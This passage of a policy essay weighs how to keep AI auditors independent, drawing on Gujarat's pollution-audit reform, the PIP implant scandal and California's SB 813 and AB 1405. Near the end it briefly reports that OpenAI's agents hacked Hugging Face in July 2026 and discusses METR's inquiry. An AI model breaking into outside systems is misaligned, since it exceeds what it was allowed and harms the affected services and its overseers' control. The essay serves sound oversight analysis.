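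| Incident reports | Reveal harm, but not its cause | Reveal harm, but not its cause | Reveal harm, but not its cause | Reveal failures that the tests missed |
| Findings that expire | End reliance on the old result | End reliance, if the finding names the setting | End reliance, if the finding names a limit | No help, because nothing has changed |

If every change cancelled an audit, a company might delay an urgent security fix to keep its clean report, or pay for so many audits that each became superficial. A sensible rule would match the amount of re-checking to the change. After a small update, the company could automatically rerun the audit's most important tests and send the auditor the results, but a new model or a new group of users would require a new audit. Brundage and colleagues also want automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a service's behaviour and configuration.

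An expiry condition also works only if someone notices that it has been triggered. A vendor knows when it retrains its model, and a customer's auditor can look for signs of retraining from outside. But only the welfare office can know what share of its claimants are self-employed, so the 15 percent limit has no effect unless the office tracks that share and is required to report it to the auditor.

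## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor who states strict limits on a finding makes the report less useful to the company that ordered it. That company usually chose the auditor and pays the fee, and it can hire another auditor next year if it dislikes the result.

### Why leniency pays

Suppose an audit firm has ten clients, each worth $250,000 in future fees, and one client's hiring tool fails its test. If the firm reports the failure, that client leaves and the firm keeps $2.25 million of business. If it reports a pass, it keeps all $2.5 million unless someone finds out, in which case it loses everything. On average, the false pass is more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. Since hardly anyone repeats an AI audit, the real chance is probably lower.

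A company can also shop for a lenient auditor without anybody lying. Suppose most experts would fail a tool, but each of five honest auditors has a separate 20 percent chance of passing it. A company that consults all five has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one who will pass it. AI auditing is especially vulnerable to this because it has few settled criteria.

Credit rating agencies face the same pressure. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

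### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best experiment on fixing the problem. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to one of their funders, plants paid about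 $510 per audit on average, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about $850. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back their audit work because they could not do it accurately at a profit.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the pollution board tested a reform on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the reform had four parts:

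1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, about $960 in the first year, which covered proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits, without warning, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate third earned about $1,120 per plant and the least accurate about $745.

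The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

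Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* relays from one of the researchers that auditors in the old system reported only 7 percent of plants exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. Some auditors worked under the old system and the reform at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reform, so it did not work merely by attracting more honest people.

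The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants responded because they knew the board would now get reliable reports, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Average particulate levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, which was still above the limit of 150.

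Better audits and re-checks cost about $580 more per plant per year. The researchers put the value of the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per plant, but they consider this estimate too uncertain to show that society gained overall. They also tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the re-checks or the higher fee. They did find some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

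In 2015 the pollution board extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have a say, and the plants pay a fixed price.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the incentives in AI are much the same, and parts of the reform would suit narrow audits well. In a New York bias audit, a second auditor with the same records should get the same ratios, so the city could re-check one audit in five and strike off auditors whose figures were wrong. In the example of the firm with ten clients, a 20 percent chance of exposure would cut the expected value of a false pass to $2 million, less than the $2.25 million the firm would keep by being honest. Randomly assigning auditors would also help, because a client could no longer punish an honest auditor by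 leaving.

A judgement is much harder to re-check than a pollution reading, which is a number with a legal limit. If one auditor concludes that a developer's safeguards are adequate and a second disagrees, both may be competent and honest. An accuracy bonus would then reward the first auditor for guessing what the second will think. The second auditor could still check the first one's work, for example by confirming that the tests took place and that the report did not omit bad results. Those checks would catch the worst abuses, but they would not settle how safe a system needs to be.

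Gujarat also had more willing auditors than it needed, and the plants' outlets were easy to sample, whereas an AI auditor often cannot measure anything without the developer's help. The better reports reduced pollution only because the board might act on them. New York's hiring law has no pass mark, so its audits carry no such threat.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also fail without falsifying anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had hired, certified the company's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors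 uncovered the fraud in 2010.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, ruling on a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice found that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

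The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation changed the duties of certifiers, known as notified bodies, which must now make at least one unannounced visit to a manufacturer every five years and test samples of its products. AI audits need similar unannounced checks, because a developer that knows the date of an audit can tidy its records or switch on safeguards that it normally leaves off.

### California's two laws

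On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems, but neither requires any company to be audited.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. The enacted text directs the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it examines, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

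A rule against paying for results would stop the crudest bribery, but companies could still choose lenient IVOs and drop strict ones, which is how the market worked in Gujarat.

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the client that would be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee does not count as such a relationship. They also may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on taking such a job for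 12 months afterwards.

The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This is a good rule, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client. The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. But outsiders who never see the report will rarely have grounds to complain, and a client with a flattering report has no reason to. New York's hiring law had a similar weakness. The most useful complaints may come from auditors' own employees, whom the audit law protects if they report misconduct.

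Neither law provides for re-checking audits. Both rely mainly on qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal. Gujarat already had similar safeguards when 29 percent of readings were false passes.

### The arguments over the laws

Supporters see the laws as groundwork. California lawmakers had tried several times to require audits of AI, but by July 2026 they had passed no such requirement. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes this to the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, which standards they must apply and who holds them to account. The Omidyar Network, which supported the bills, liked that the state would set the goals and independent experts would check whether companies met them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex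 (2026) to expect more rules and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813. In a letter two weeks before the signing, it called the bill premature because the state had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine (Business Software Alliance, 2026). It objected that the bill did not require IVOs to have a minimum amount of experience, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts may trust them because the state has designated them. It preferred that California rely on international standards and accreditation rather than build its own scheme.

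The alliance's other main worry in the letter was lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The alliance complained that the law doesn't explain how a standard is identified, and feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

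The objection about competence is the most serious. The agency can still meet it by writing demanding criteria before 2028, but the law does not require it to. The objection about timing is weaker. In April 2025, the same trade group had argued against mandatory audits because AI auditing lacked "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). Together, these positions would prevent the state from either requiring audits or qualifying auditors, because each step would have to wait for the other. Self-assessment does not solve the problem, because the company judges its own work.

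The legislature did remove several provisions that the industry disliked. In late August it dropped a planned commission on AI standards and the duty to write minimum and advanced safety standards. California will therefore designate experts in assessing AI without having its own standard for them to apply. Under a much earlier draft, if a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers were right to drop this presumption, because it would have made a certificate from a lenient certifier much more valuable.

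Virginia's more cautious bill, HB 797, concerns a study of whether to license AI auditors. A study delays any protection, but it could show what a licensing exam should test before the state issues any licences.

### Too few auditors, and what they need from developers

New York's hiring law created work for firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, and professional bodies like the Institute of Internal Auditors now offer credentials. This may be enough for audits that produce tables of selection rates, but few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and demand is about to grow. Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028, and a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year.

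Stricter rules can make the shortage of auditors worse. The California Legislature's *AB 1405*, an analysis of the 2025 version, put the cost of running the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If 50 registered auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might put a small non-profit out of business. A longer ban on auditors taking jobs with clients would have had a similar drawback, since AI companies hire from the same small group of experts.

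METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how much an auditor may depend on the company it examines. OpenAI asked for the inquiry and limited it to the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

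METR explains in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* that it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. But the analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models, and it relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. These details come from the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on a senator's website.

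Free credits are less corrupting than a fee, because METR cannot pay salaries with them. Still, $400,000 is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire basic audit, and an investigator who needs that much computing for the next inquiry has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Neither California law deals with free computing. If the auditor analyses the agents with a model from the same family, that model might share their blind spots, but using a competitor's model would mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to the competitor. Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers would avoid both problems, though the model would probably be weaker.

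The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Companies currently decide whether to invite these researchers and which questions they may ask.

### Comparing the remedies

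Assigning auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because the company no longer chooses who audits it. It would work best where there are many similar audits and many people qualified to do them. New York could start with its audits of hiring tools. Random assignment suits frontier developers less well, because few auditors are qualified and a new one might need months to learn how a company works. An auditor who moves between rival developers would also know the secrets of each. A public body could instead choose from a short list and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as an auditor's work for a competitor.

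If auditors are paid from pooled fees, their income doesn't depend on any one client. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests using government money or a common fund to keep evaluators independent of any given developer. But developers would still choose their own evaluators, so a lenient one could still win more work. The Gujarat reform changed both how auditors were chosen and how they were paid. A pool could also buy computing. If five developers each paid in $2 million a year, an inquiry that needed $400,000 of computing would use 4 percent of the fund. The developers should not control the pool, or auditors would have to avoid offending the whole industry instead of one client.

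A public overseer can catch bad auditors no matter who pays them. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. California's registry gives the state a much weaker version of these powers. An overseer of AI auditors should also repeat some of their work without waiting for a complaint. Fully repeating one audit in five would add about 20 percent to the total cost, and repeating only the most important tests would add much less. The overseer would need its own technical staff, an area where New York's consumer department struggled.

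Liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue its auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be careful even if no official is watching, but the PIP cases show how slowly it works and how much the outcome depends on the country. Courts also need a standard of care to judge an auditor against, and AI auditing has few. The auditor's assets limit the threat too, since a non-profit with a few million dollars could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Strict liability might drive such organisations out of auditing and leave the work to large firms that can afford insurance.

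The state could also do the audits itself. Government inspectors don't need repeat business and can have legal powers to enter and to demand records. But a government is a poor judge of its own welfare software, and more inspections do not guarantee better behaviour. The Gujarat researchers tested this too. Retired officials of the pollution board inspected a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which raised inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board cited these plants for violations more than twice as often but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. In the preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. The estimated effect was about half that of the audit reform, so a real but smaller improvement is possible.

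For hiring tools and similar software, the Gujarat package of assigned auditors, fixed fees and random re-checks is probably best, because a second auditor can repeat the calculations. For frontier developers, a publicly run pool that pays for both staff and computing would do more good at first, since re-checks cannot settle disagreements about what is safe. In the meantime, California could improve its scheme through AB 1405, which lets the agency adopt further standards of independence. The agency could restore the 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with clients, or require auditors to disclose any free computing they receive. Taking the choice of auditor away from companies would almost certainly require a new law.
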